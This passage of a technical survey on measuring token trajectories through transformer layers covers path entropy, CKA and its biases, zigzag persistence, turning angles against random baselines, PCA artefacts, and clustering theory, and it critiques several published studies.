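Randomizing the patches' colours reduced the network's accuracy from 96.5% to 54%, which is evidence that the network relied on the patches. The paths alone didn't establish this. Kroeger and Bindschaedler say that paths provide statistical correlation, not causal proof. Their working hypothesis is that inputs with the same path go through the same intermediate concepts, but two inputs in one cluster can still differ in ways that later layers use.

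Two of their measures can be applied directly to tokens. Path agreement is the share of layers at which two paths have the same label, so 2 → 5 → 1 and 2 → 3 → 1 agree at two layers out of three. On a task of recognizing hair colour, the paths of images with added noise agreed with the originals at 96% of layers. A comparison with chance is useful here too, because with two equally large clusters per layer, even unrelated paths agree at half the layers on average. Faithfulness measures how well a separate classifier can predict the network's output from the path alone, and it reached 90% on the same task. For hidden states, this would be called a test of readability.

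### Path entropy

Fragmentation is the extent to which tokens spread over different paths. One can measure it by the entropy of the paths:

$$H = -\sum_p q_p \ln q_p$$

Here $q_p$ is the share of tokens that follow path $p$. The exponential of $H$ is an effective number of paths. It equals 1 if all tokens take the same path and 4 if they are divided equally among four. For the cat and dog images, the shares are about 0.458, 0.457 and 0.085, so the entropy is 0.92 and the effective number of paths is 2.5, out of a possible 24.

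Suppose an analyst follows eight occurrences of "bank" through three layers.

| Path | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| 1 → 2 → 1 | 4 |
| 1 → 2 → 3 | 2 |
| 1 → 4 → 3 | 2 |

The shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so $H$ is 1.04 and the effective number of paths is 2.8. Splitting the entropy by layer shows where the occurrences separate. All eight occurrences start in one cluster, so the first layer adds 0. At the second layer they split into six and two, which adds 0.56. At the third, the six split into four and two, which adds 0.75 × 0.64, or 0.48, for a total of 1.04.

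The final layer has two clusters of four occurrences each, but they don't match the division at the second layer. Two occurrences left the majority at the second layer, and two more joined them in cluster 3 later. Path entropy still counts the earlier and later departures as separate routes because it includes every earlier division, so it can't fall with depth. The entropy of a single layer's labels, 0.69 at the final layer, shows whether the tokens are together at that layer.

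The same arithmetic can measure splitting and merging between two layers without setting a minimum overlap or pairing clusters. Splitting is the entropy of the later labels within each earlier cluster, averaged across clusters and weighted by their size. Merging is the same calculation with the two layers exchanged. In the example with 12 tokens, each cluster at layer 4 goes to a single cluster at layer 5, so splitting is 0. Of the nine tokens in P, five came from A and four from B, which gives an entropy of 0.69. P has three quarters of all the tokens, so merging is 0.75 × 0.69, or 0.52. If A instead divides into groups of three and two while B and C stay as they are, merging is 0 and splitting is 5/12 × 0.67, or 0.28.

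Path entropy depends strongly on sample size. The maximum is ln 8, or 2.08, for eight occurrences of a word and 3.69 for forty, so a common word can look more fragmented than a rare one just because it occurs more often. Comparisons between words therefore need equal numbers of occurrences. With many clusters or layers, nearly every token may have its own path, so the entropy mostly reflects sample size. Five clusters at each of 12 layers allow about 244 million paths, and 1,228 words can follow only a tiny fraction of them. Shuffling the cluster labels among tokens within each layer shows what entropy the cluster sizes alone would produce. If the observed entropy is far lower, knowing a token's cluster at one layer helps to predict its cluster at others.

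### Comparing neighbours without clusters

All these measures depend on the settings of a clustering algorithm. One way to avoid this is to compare each token's neighbours directly. Nearest-neighbour stability is the share of tokens whose nearest neighbour is the same token at two successive layers. If 450 tokens have states at both layers and 405 of them keep their nearest neighbour, the stability is 0.9.

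If a token has two almost equally near neighbours, a tiny movement can change which one is nearest and lower the score. Comparing the ten nearest neighbours makes the score steadier. Chance overlap is low, since two random sets of ten from 450 tokens share only about 2% of their members. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) uses neighbourhoods to study image networks, where images start near images of various classes and end up near others of their own class.

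High stability at each step doesn't guarantee stability over the whole model. If 5% of tokens permanently change neighbours at every layer, independently of earlier changes, only about 54% will have kept their original neighbour after 12 layers. Distant layers are therefore worth comparing as well as adjacent ones.

### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the similarities between *all* pairs of tokens at two layers. Let $X$ and $Y$ contain the states at the two layers, with one row per token, after subtracting each layer's average. The linear version is

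$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The value lies between 0 and 1. As *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains, it stays the same if one rotates all the states together or multiplies them by one number, but not under every invertible linear transformation. This makes CKA attractive for comparing layers, because a layer that merely turned the whole cloud of tokens would not register as a change.

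*transformers resist their own architecture* finds CKA close to 1 between neighbouring layers in all its models and infers that the clusters are consistent too. There are several reasons to doubt that inference.

First, CKA can miss a complete exchange of neighbours. *Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?* gives the example of tokens A and B forming one pair and C and D another, then regrouping as A with C and B with D. It claims that CKA barely changes, but whether that is true depends on the other tokens in the text. If these are the only four tokens and the pairs sit at 1 and −1 on a line, CKA falls to 0. But if there are two such groups of four, 20 apart along another coordinate, and both exchange partners, every token changes its nearest neighbour and CKA is still 0.9999, because the gap between the groups accounts for nearly all of its value.

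A single token with a long state vector can have the same effect. If we add a fifth token whose state has length 100 along its own coordinate at both layers, CKA rises from 0 to more than 0.9999, even though the original four regroup exactly as before. Scaling every state to length 1 first, as the post does, lowers CKA to 0.04. Davari and colleagues pointed out CKA's sensitivity to outliers in 2022.

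Small samples also push CKA upwards. For two unrelated sets of random states with $n$ tokens and $d$ independent coordinates of equal variance, linear CKA is approximately

$$\frac{d}{n+d}$$

This is 0.63 with 450 tokens and 768 coordinates, and 0.97 with the post's shortest prompt, which has about 23 tokens. Real hidden states vary mainly along fewer directions, so the inflation will usually be smaller, but a value near 1 on a short prompt may mean very little. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* covers how to remove this kind of bias. An analyst should use a corrected formula or at least compute CKA on random states of the same size.

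Finally, small changes between neighbouring layers can add up to a large change over many layers. Suppose the tokens vary along only one direction at each layer, so that their positions along it form a vector with one entry per token. CKA between two layers is then the squared cosine of the angle between their vectors. If the vector turns by 10 degrees at every layer, neighbouring layers have a CKA of 0.97, which looks stable. But after nine layers the vector has turned by 90 degrees, and CKA with the starting layer is 0. In a transformer, neighbouring layers will be similar anyway as long as the updates are small compared with the states they are added to.

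CKA can also fall when the neighbours haven't changed. Four tokens at 0, 1, 3 and 7 on a line might move to 0, 1, 10 and 100. The six distances between them keep the same order from shortest to longest, but CKA is 0.90. *Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?* treats a drop of more than 0.05 as a possible end of a stable stretch, so this move would count as one. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves more generally that two sets of states with the same order of distances can pass a test based on neighbours and fail one based on CKA. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) goes further and shows that linear CKA can tend to 0 for pairs of networks that compute the same function, because CKA is sensitive to duplicated features and unequal scaling.

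Some versions of CKA give more weight to nearby points, using a kernel that determines how fast similarity fades with distance. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), CKA with a wide kernel agreed closely with linear CKA, while a narrow kernel gave noticeably different patterns. For questions about small clusters, a narrow kernel or a direct comparison of neighbours is more suitable. Linear CKA is better for checking whether the broad arrangement of the tokens has changed.

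### Zigzag persistence

Zigzag persistence, a method from topology, follows groups through merges and splits without pairing them across layers. At each layer, the analyst draws a graph that links near neighbours. For each two successive layers, the analyst also draws an intermediate graph containing only the links present in both. Every connected group in this intermediate graph lies inside one group at the layer before and one at the layer after, and so links the two.

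Suppose that, in the 12-token example, A, B and C are connected groups at layer 4 whose internal links all survive to layer 5. The intermediate graph has three groups. Two of them lie inside P, so the method ends one group's interval. If P splits in two at layer 6, the next intermediate graph has two groups inside P, and a new interval begins. The method produces a list of these intervals, each giving the layers between which a group is separate, from its start at a split to its end at a merge when both occur. It requires no minimum overlap and treats both directions through the layers the same way. It can also follow loops of tokens if the analyst fills in the triangles of the graph.

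Gardinazzi and colleagues have applied zigzag persistence to language models. When the method is used to count clusters, a single stray link in the graph between two large groups makes them count as one. The number of neighbours linked at each layer therefore needs the same checks as the minimum cluster size in HDBSCAN. The intervals also don't identify a cluster's successor by its tokens, so an analyst who wants to know which words merged still has to look at the tokens in each group.

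### Clustering all the layers together

Pooling the states from every layer and clustering them once would make matching unnecessary, because cluster 7 would be the same region of the space at every layer. However, that region may not have the same meaning at every layer.

Suppose the difference between the money and river senses of "bank" lies along the first coordinate at layer 4 and along the second at layer 8.

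| | Layer 4 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| River | (−3, 0) | (0, −3) |

Both layers separate the senses equally well. But the money state at layer 4 is 4.24 away from both the money state and the river state at layer 8, so a clustering of all four states has no basis for putting the two money states together. If we add a third coordinate that is 0 for every state at layer 4 and 10 for every state at layer 8, k-means with two clusters will group the states by layer rather than by sense.

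*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) measured how far such directions turn in real models. For each of 17 concepts, including negation, sarcasm and urgency, Henry used about 250 pairs of texts. Each pair has one text that expresses the concept and a contrast text that is meant not to. At every layer, the concept's direction runs from the average final-token state of the contrast texts to the average for the texts that express the concept. Henry divided each model's depth into segments around the layers where the two kinds of text separate best, and compared the direction at the start and end of each segment.

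Across 493 combinations of concept and model, the average cosine was 0.285. Of the 29 models, GPT-2 had the lowest average, at 0.103, and Qwen2.5-3B had the highest, at 0.489. To see how much estimation error lowered these values, Henry computed each direction twice at the same layer, from separate halves of the texts. In seven models, these two estimates had an average cosine of 0.970. Most of the gap between 0.970 and 0.285 must therefore come from differences between the layers.

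The exact size of the rotation is less certain. Henry measured the 0.970 at layers where the concept separates best, but the directions at the start of a segment are noisier, and noise lowers a cosine. The result also depends on how the method divides the depth, since longer segments leave more room for rotation. The largest change in a single step is a more robust measure, as it was almost unrelated to segment length. It averaged 0.380 on a scale where 0 means no rotation and 1 means a right angle, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.62, or an angle of about 52 degrees.

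The second version of the article withdraws several claims from the first. One idea that did not hold up is that the layer just after a segment is an especially good place to read a concept. That layer did better than other layers at similar depth in 263 of the 493 cases, about as often as chance would predict. The rotation finding doesn't depend on that claim, but it describes averages over many texts, and single tokens may turn more or less than the averages do.

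Clustering each layer separately and then comparing the clusters' members avoids the problem, because rotating all the states at one layer together doesn't change which tokens are close to each other. An analyst who wants a common set of clusters can subtract each layer's average and find the rotation that best aligns each layer with the one before. It is safest to fit the rotation on one set of texts and use it on another, because with fewer tokens than coordinates, a fitted rotation has a lot of freedom and may align the layers well only for the tokens used to fit it.

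Whichever version the analyst uses, a table of how many states in each pooled cluster come from each layer will reveal the most common failure, which is clusters that mainly group states by layer. If nearly all of a cluster's states come from layer 6, leaving it at layer 7 doesn't distinguish one token from the others.

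## Measuring and drawing the shape of a path

Clusters show which tokens are close together at each layer. Analysts can also measure a single token's trajectory, such as how far it travels and how sharply it turns. Simply adding updates together produces a typical value for each of these measures, so a result means little unless the analyst knows that value.

### Length, similarity and turning angle

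Write $u^l = h^l - h^{l-1}$ for the update that layer $l$ adds. Its length $\|u^l\|$ is the step length, and the sum of all step lengths is the total length of the trajectory. The adjacent similarity is the cosine of $h^{l-1}$ and $h^l$. The turning angle compares two successive updates:

$$\theta^l = \arccos \frac{u^l \cdot u^{l+1}}{\|u^l\|\,\|u^{l+1}\|}$$

The turning angle between two consecutive updates is 0 degrees if both point the same way and 180 degrees if the second reverses the first. A model with $L$ layers gives $L-1$ turning angles. Another measure is the path's total length divided by its chord, the straight-line distance from the first state to the last, which is 1 for a straight path and larger for an indirect one.

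The toy token from the beginning moves from (1.0, 0.0) to (1.1, 0.8) to (0.5, 1.3). Its steps have lengths 0.81 and 0.78, for a total of 1.59. The chord is 1.39, so the ratio of path length to chord is 1.14. The cosine similarities between adjacent points are 0.81 and 0.84, and the turning angle between the two steps is 57 degrees.

Many authors call the turning angle "curvature", but others use the word differently. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) uses it for the cosine distance between successive updates, leaving out the embedding. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how the path bends from one token to the next within a single layer. *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026) defines "directional curvature" as the cosine between successive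 updates. That value is highest for a straight path, although the paper describes high values as abrupt turns.

### What addition alone produces

Suppose a layer adds an update at right angles to the state, with 30% of the state's length. The new state is √(1 + 0.3²), or 1.044, times as long as the old one, and the cosine between the two is 1/1.044, or 0.96. If ten layers do this, and every update is also at right angles to the starting state, the cosine between the first and last states is 1/1.044¹⁰, or 0.65. The state has then turned by 49 degrees, even though neighbouring layers look almost identical.

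If the updates stay the same length while the state grows, the similarity between adjacent states rises from 0.96 at the first step to 0.98 at the tenth. An analyst might conclude that the model is converging on an interpretation, even though the updates haven't shrunk.

The next table compares three paths. Each starts from a state of length 1 and has ten updates of length 0.3 at right angles to that state.

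| Directions of the updates | Cosine of first and last state | Turning angle | Total length divided by chord |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0.32 | 0° | 1.0 |
| Independent | 0.73 | 90° | 3.2 |
| Alternately forwards and back | 1.00 | 180° | Undefined, because the path ends where it began |

The adjacent similarity is at least 0.96 at every step of all three paths, so it hardly distinguishes them.

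Independent updates turn by about 90 degrees because random directions in many dimensions are nearly at right angles. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between them averages 0 with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. For 768 dimensions, that is 0.036, or about 2 degrees either side of 90. Because the steps are nearly perpendicular, a path of $n$ independent steps of length $s$ is $ns$ long but ends only about $s\sqrt{n}$ from its start, so the ratio of total length to chord is about $\sqrt{n}$.

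### Turning angles in trained encoders

Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025), in *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*, compared trained models with this baseline. They took a noun or verb from each of 100 sentences and followed it through 12 BERT-style models. For each path, they generated 1,000 control paths with the same step lengths but random directions.

In the 12-layer BERT, the control paths had an average ratio of 3.42, close to √12, while the real paths averaged 5.29. Of the 1,100 turning angles in the real paths, 25 were below 80 degrees and 20 were above 100. All the angles in the control paths were between 80 and 100 degrees. The researchers conclude that chance can't explain the results and interpret them as signs of a curved space, by analogy with general relativity.

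This model's turning angles can be explained without that interpretation. About 96% of them are within 10 degrees of a right angle, and independent updates spread evenly over about 140 dimensions would produce the same share. The control spreads its steps evenly over all 768 dimensions, which real updates are unlikely to do.

The architecture may explain the high ratio. BERT normalizes the sum after each addition, so its states keep roughly the same length and successive updates have to cancel in part. Imagine states of length 1 that each layer turns in an independent random direction, with an adjacent similarity of 0.82. After 12 layers, the ratio is 5.3, even though the text has had no influence on the path. (This simple model can't be the whole story, because its average turning angle of 95 degrees would put more angles above 100 than below 80.)

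The angles in the 24-layer BERT are harder to explain by chance, since 527 of 2,300 were below 80 degrees and only 106 were above 100. Successive updates often point in similar directions, but this could be because all tokens share a drift from layer to layer, in which case the angles would not be evidence about particular words.

Di Sipio and colleagues also tested the effect of context, using 50 sets of sentences. They compared the path of "bank" in "They went to the river bank yesterday" with its path after deleting either "river" or "yesterday". Deleting "river" changed the path more. However, deleting "river" also moves "bank" one position to the left, which changes the learned position vector BERT adds to it. Deleting "yesterday" doesn't move "bank". Replacing "river" with another word would have kept "bank" in the same position.

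### A path that all texts share

*Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* describes such a shared drift in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 1,024 coordinates per token. The final tokens of the passages from *Walden* stay close to a common average path as they move through the layers.

To find out how many directions matter, the researchers kept only the main directions of the states after each layer and measured how much the final prediction changed. With 256 directions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original prediction was about 10% of the divergence between unrelated texts. The main directions turn slowly with depth, so a different set of 256 matters at each layer. The researchers therefore describe the states as lying on a curved, low-dimensional surface. They tested only the prediction at the last token.

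They then model the movement as an average linear change plus a random remainder:

$$x(t+\tau) = U_{t+\tau}\,\Lambda\,U_t^\top\, x(t) + w$$

Here $x(t)$ is the state after layer $t$, and the columns of $U_t$ are the main directions at that layer. The formula expresses the state in these directions and multiplies each coordinate by the ratio of the later layer's singular value to the earlier one's. $\Lambda$ contains these ratios. The results become the coordinates along the later layer's main directions. Each coordinate of the remainder $w$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance $0.64\,e^{0.18(t+\tau)}$, which grows by about 20% per layer.

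The researchers show that the predicted and true positions form almost the same cloud. A linear classifier could tell them apart with only 46% to 61% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. But much of this agreement is automatic, because the formula rescales the earlier cloud to match the singular values and main directions of the later one, regardless of how individual tokens moved. Suppose three tokens lie at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, then move to 3, −3 and 0 at a later layer. The formula multiplies every position by 3 and predicts −3, 0 and 3. The predicted cloud matches the true one exactly, even though the predicted position of every token is wrong.

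The size of the remainder is a better test of how well the model predicts the paths of single tokens. Its variance depends on the target layer, not the starting layer, so predicting layer 13 from layer 12 is no more accurate than predicting it from layer 4. If the linear part predicted individual tokens well, the shorter prediction should be more accurate. The study therefore gives good evidence of how the cloud of states moves, but much weaker evidence that a single token's path is predictable.

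The model also fits poorly in the first layers of all the networks and in the last layer of some. It fails in GPT-2 with random weights, where the paths are nearly straight and parallel. But passages of random tokens follow a path close to that of real text, though a linear classifier can separate the two at every layer. The shared path therefore can't depend much on what a passage means, and the researchers suggest that the meaning lies in how each token deviates from it.

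Turning angles are worth measuring both before and after subtracting each layer's average update, because the average can hide changes in a token's own direction. Suppose a token's updates at two successive layers are (5, 1) and (5, −1), and the average update is (5, 0) at both layers. The raw turning angle is about 23 degrees. After subtracting the average, the updates are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the turning angle is 180 degrees.

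### Simple measures and correct answers

Earlier studies had linked the shape of a path to the content of a text. For example, *Curved Inference* (Manson, 2025) associates bends in the residual stream with urgency and moral framing. Damirchi and colleagues asked whether measures of a path's shape could be used to identify the correct answer to a question. They appended each candidate answer to the question, ran the text through Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5-14B, and recorded the state of every token at every layer.

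The researchers tried step length, how it changes from layer to layer, two versions of curvature, and total length. Step length did best, but no measure consistently matched the models' own accuracy across the four benchmarks. Even these results are optimistic, because the researchers knew the correct answers when they looked for useful rules. The results got worse when they used only the answer's tokens, only the last token, or an average over tokens.

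Damirchi and colleagues point out that all these measures reduce an update to a single number and lose its direction. They therefore trained an LSTM, a small neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time, on the updates themselves. They trained it on one set of questions and tested it on eight others. The table shows the average percent accuracy on those eight sets for Llama 3.1 8B.

| What the classifier receives | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy | Trained on OpenBookQA |
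|---|---|---|---|
| One state from the middle layer (linear probe) | 70.5 | 71.0 | 65.1 |
| All updates, in order | 79.3 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| All updates, without their order | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| All states, in order | 83.6 | 76.6 | 69.9 |
| Updates of the final token only | 73.7 | 76.1 | Not reported |

The LSTM did better than the probe, but it also received far more data and could learn more complicated rules. The states did better than the updates in two of the three cases, so the results only partly support the researchers' argument that updates generalize better because they leave out fixed information about the words. Updates also carry some information about the words, since the first layer's update depends on the token's embedding. The final token's row is the closest to a token trajectory as defined here, and its advantage over the probe is modest in one case and clear in the other.

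The LSTM classifier scored higher on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ after training on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, than after training on BoolQ itself (96.9% versus 85.1%). It may be picking up some feature of how the researchers formatted the answers. They acknowledge that the features it learns remain implicit, so a high score doesn't show what distinguishes the path of a correct answer.

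### Checking a published result

Pandey and colleagues make much stronger claims for simple measures. They ran 150 prompts, 30 of each of five types, through GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and averaged the states over each prompt. The mean turning angle was 0.71 to 0.83 radians (41 to 48 degrees) for reasoning prompts and 0.27 to 0.31 radians (15 to 18 degrees) for prompts that varied the wording of a short phrase. They suggest that the turning angle tracks how much computation a task needs.

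Besides difficulty, the prompts differ in length, punctuation and sentence structure, any of which could affect the path. One of the short prompts is "cat", while one of the reasoning prompts has 18 tokens, ranking A above B and B above C and then leaving the model to complete the comparison between A and C. A fairer comparison would use prompts of equal length and similar wording, only some of which require an inference.

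Pandey and colleagues also report, for all three models together, that short prompts have the shortest paths. This is surprising, since one would expect them to have the longest paths in GPT-2. "Cat" is a single token in GPT-2, so it is in the first position, where states become very long in the middle layers and short again at the end. Its path should therefore lead far out and back. In an 18-token prompt, the first token's path is averaged with 17 others. Scaling the states to length 1 before measuring the paths could explain the result, but the article mentions such scaling only for other measures.

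Another check is that the angles between successive states, measured from the zero point, can add up to at most 180 degrees plus the sum of the turning angles, since a straight path sweeps through at most 180 degrees and each turn can add no more than its own angle. For the short prompts in GPT-2, the 11 turning angles average 0.31 radians and add up to 195 degrees, so the limit is 375 degrees.

The article gives similarities between adjacent layers in GPT-2 as 0.35 to 0.55 in the first quarter of the layers, 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle half, and 0.60 to 0.70 in the last quarter. Even the highest value in each range would require angles totaling about 500 degrees. The article doesn't list similarities by prompt type, so the short prompts may have had higher ones than the rest. But the turning angles of all five types together allow only about 530 degrees, so the figures can agree only if the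 similarities were near the top of their ranges and the paths wound around the zero point in almost a single plane.

The researchers set the boundaries between these three ranges by formula, at one quarter and three quarters of a model's depth. They call the ranges phases of computation and stress that the boundaries fall at the same relative depth in all three models, but the formula would produce this result for any model.

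The article's results on ambiguous words are the least reliable. It reports that in GPT-2, the two states of a word like "bank" end up 5.6 times as far apart as they began. The distances in the text, 0.11 and 0.67, give a ratio of 6.1. A figure caption gives 6.5 and says that the ratio comes from "mock data". The difference between 5.6 and 6.1 might arise because an average of ratios can differ from a ratio of averages. The caption may be left over from a draft, or the figure may show invented numbers.

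The ratios for the other two models, 4.9 and 5.1, have another problem. TinyLlama and Qwen2.5 don't add position vectors, so "bank" has the same state at layer 0 in both sentences, which would make the starting distance 0 and the ratio undefined. If the researchers averaged over whole sentences instead, the starting distance would not be 0, but the ratio would describe how the sentences separate, not how the two states of "bank" do.

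Pandey and colleagues acknowledge several limits: three small models of one general type, a narrow set of prompts, averages that hide individual tokens, and dependence on the coordinate system. They call their findings observational and say that causal claims would need interventions. The inconsistencies are more serious than these limits because they put the measurements in doubt. These criticisms apply to the June 2026 version, and a revision could correct the errors. The researchers have released their code and report that recording all the states takes under four hours on one consumer graphics card, so others can check the numbers. Until somebody does, the article is better used as a source of measures to try than as evidence about reasoning.

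### One projection or one per layer

To draw paths, most analysts reduce the states to two coordinates with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to the first along which they vary most, and so on. The picture depends on which states the analyst uses to find these directions.

Fitting a separate projection at each layer changes the axes from layer to layer. Suppose four tokens are at (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and at the next layer the last two have moved to (0, 5) and (0, −5). The first coordinate varies most at the earlier layer and the second at the later one, so the axes swap. The token at (4, 0) hasn't moved, but in the plot it jumps from the horizontal axis to the vertical one. Separate projections work for comparing tokens within a layer, but one shouldn't draw lines between points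 from different layers.

Fitting one projection to the states of all layers keeps the axes fixed across layers. Ning and colleagues do this after leaving out the first token and scaling every state to length 1, because the long states of the late layers would otherwise dominate the plot. Even then, most of the variation may lie between layers, in which case the plot shows the movement that all tokens share and hides the differences between them. Subtracting each layer's average state before fitting makes those differences visible.

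Pandey and colleagues fit their projection to layer 0 only and use it for all later layers. The resulting plot can't show an update at right angles to the main directions of layer 0. If the analyst also scales the states to length 1, the plot can show tokens converging when they aren't. In the earlier example with ten updates of 30%, the scaled state's component along its starting direction shrinks to 0.65, so every token drifts towards the centre of the plot.

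### Why random paths look smooth

A smooth curve through the layers looks like evidence of an orderly process, but a random walk produces one too. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, prove this for walks with many steps and far more dimensions than steps. After step $t$ of $n$, the position along the $k$-th principal component is proportional to

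$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right)$$

The first component traces half a cosine wave and the second a full one. Because $\cos 2a = 2\cos^2 a - 1$, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. The $k$-th component accounts for $6/(\pi^2 k^2)$ of the variance, which is 61% for the first and 15% for the second.

PCA gives the same picture for every path whose steps have the same length and are at right angles to each other, because PCA depends only on the distances between the points. In such a path, the squared distance between two points is the number of steps between them times the squared step length, regardless of which perpendicular directions the steps take.

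The result holds even for fairly short walks. For the 13 states of a token in a 12-layer model, if the steps are independent and equal in length, the first two principal components explain 61% and 16% of the variance. A plot of this token would therefore capture 77% of the variance and show a gentle arc, although the path turns by 90 degrees at every layer. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's experiments tracked the weights of image models during training, but the mathematics applies to any sequence of points that meets the conditions.

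An analyst should therefore draw a random path with the same step lengths alongside the real one, using the same method for both. Bends are informative only if the random path lacks them, and their angles should be calculated from the full vectors. UMAP needs even more care. In some of Ning and colleagues' runs on LLaMa, a few outliers squeezed nearly all the other points into a small area. In one run they inspected, the outliers came from punctuation and formatting tokens.

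## Comparing with untrained models, shuffled data and theory

Random weights can produce clusters, just as random steps can produce a smooth path. In some untrained models, attention puts roughly equal weight on every token. If the weights are exactly equal, every position receives the same output, so the layer adds the same vector to every state. In the simplest case, that vector is the average of the states. Two tokens that start at (1, 0) and (0, 1) then move as follows.

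| Layers | First token | Second token | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.41 |
| 1 | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.60 | 1.41 |
| 2 | (2.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 2.5) | 0.88 | 1.41 |
| 3 | (4.5, 3.5) | (3.5, 4.5) | 0.97 | 1.41 |

If each layer of an untrained model adds the same simple average to every token, the cosine similarity between two tokens approaches 1 even though the distance between them stays the same. Random weights would change the vector each layer adds, but every token would still receive the same one, so the part the tokens share tends to grow while their differences stay fixed. A report that tokens draw together with depth therefore needs a comparison with what the architecture does without training.

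### Tokens as points on a sphere

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, study this tendency mathematically. They treat depth as continuous time and tokens as points on a sphere, which is a simple way to represent normalization. The queries, keys and values that attention uses are all equal to the token's own state, because the three matrices that normally compute them are identity matrices. Token $i$ then moves with velocity

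$$\dot{x}_i = P_{x_i}\!\left(\frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot x_j}\, x_j\right), \qquad Z_i = \sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot x_k}$$

The expression in brackets is attention, an average of all $n$ tokens that gives more weight to those pointing in a similar direction to $x_i$. A larger $\beta$ shifts more of the weight to nearby tokens. $P_{x_i}$ removes the part of the average that points along $x_i$, so the token stays on the sphere. Each token therefore moves towards a weighted average of the others.

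For two tokens at an angle $\theta$, the equation reduces to

$$\dot{\theta} = -\frac{2\sin\theta}{1 + e^{\beta(1-\cos\theta)}}$$

With $\beta = 9$, two tokens 10 degrees apart approach each other at 9.3 degrees per unit of time. Two tokens at right angles approach at 0.014 degrees per unit of time, about 650 times more slowly. Nearby tokens therefore merge quickly into clusters, which then barely affect each other for a long time.

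Simulations with many tokens show the same two stages. A few clusters form quickly, then merge in pairs until only one is left. In three or more dimensions, tokens provably collapse to a single point eventually for any $\beta$, except in special arrangements such as two tokens at exactly opposite points, which never move. Geshkovski and colleagues also prove that the collapse is exponentially fast if there are at least as many dimensions as tokens. In *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, Rigollet (2025) calls the long-lived arrangements with several clusters metastable.

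The theory also has a quantity that can only rise as the tokens move, the interaction energy:

$$E_\beta = \frac{1}{2\beta n^2}\sum_{i,j} e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot x_j}$$

For two tokens and $\beta = 1$, it is 0.93 when they are at right angles and 1.36 when they coincide.

The model leaves out feed-forward blocks and multiple attention heads, and Geshkovski and colleagues describe the mathematics of the full system as an open problem. The model's tokens attend to one another in both directions, whereas tokens in GPT-2 can attend only to earlier positions. GPT-2 also leaves the running sum unnormalized, so a state vector with a large norm changes direction more slowly than the equation implies.

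ALBERT matches the theory's assumptions better, since it normalizes after each addition and uses the same weights in every layer. Geshkovski and colleagues ran ALBERT-xlarge on a paragraph from Wikipedia and plotted the cosines of all pairs of tokens. More of the cosines approached 1 as the tokens passed through the model's 24 layers, and still more did when the researchers extended the run to 48. This shows that clustering occurs in a trained model, but without an untrained one for comparison, it doesn't show what training contributed.

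### Other matrices and positional encoding

The identity matrices lead to a different result when tokens are not kept on the sphere. *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues, 2025) omits normalization and allows more general matrices. Let $W$ be the product of the query and key matrices, which determines how much tokens attend to each other, and let $V$ be the value matrix, which determines what they pass on. The tokens' behaviour depends on $A = W (V^\top)^{-1}$.

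If $A$ is symmetric, the quantity $(x_i - x_j)^\top A\,(x_i - x_j)$ never decreases, because $A\dot{x}_i$ is the gradient of a convex function. Between any two points, the change in such a gradient has a non-negative inner product with the step from one point to the other. When $A$ is positive definite, meaning that $u^\top A u$ is positive for every non-zero $u$, the quantity is a squared distance, so no two tokens get closer. When $A$ is negative definite, no two tokens get further apart, and if $W$ is positive definite as well, all tokens shrink to zero.

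With identity matrices, $A$ is the identity too, so by this theorem the tokens never approach one another. The same matrices make tokens collapse on the sphere. Both results can hold because directions can converge while distances stay the same or grow, as in the table above.

Pham and colleagues then add positional encoding. Absolute encoding, which adds a vector for each position, shifts the tokens but doesn't otherwise change their dynamics. Rotary encoding makes attention depend on how far apart two positions are, and this can make tokens spread out when they would otherwise shrink to zero. In a trained model, both the lengths of the states and the distances between them grew faster with depth under rotary encoding. They had removed normalization and the feed-forward blocks for this test, so it is weak evidence about an intact model. Still, a difference between GPT-2, which uses absolute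 encoding, and LLaMa, which uses rotary encoding, may come from the encoding rather than from anything about language.

They also trained models with the matrices constrained to either the converging or the diverging regime. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, test perplexity (a measure of prediction error) averaged over five runs was 32.37 for the unconstrained model, 33.05 for the converging one and 32.07 for the diverging one. The differences are small, but the order was the same on a second text collection and on an image task.

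### Trained and untrained models side by side

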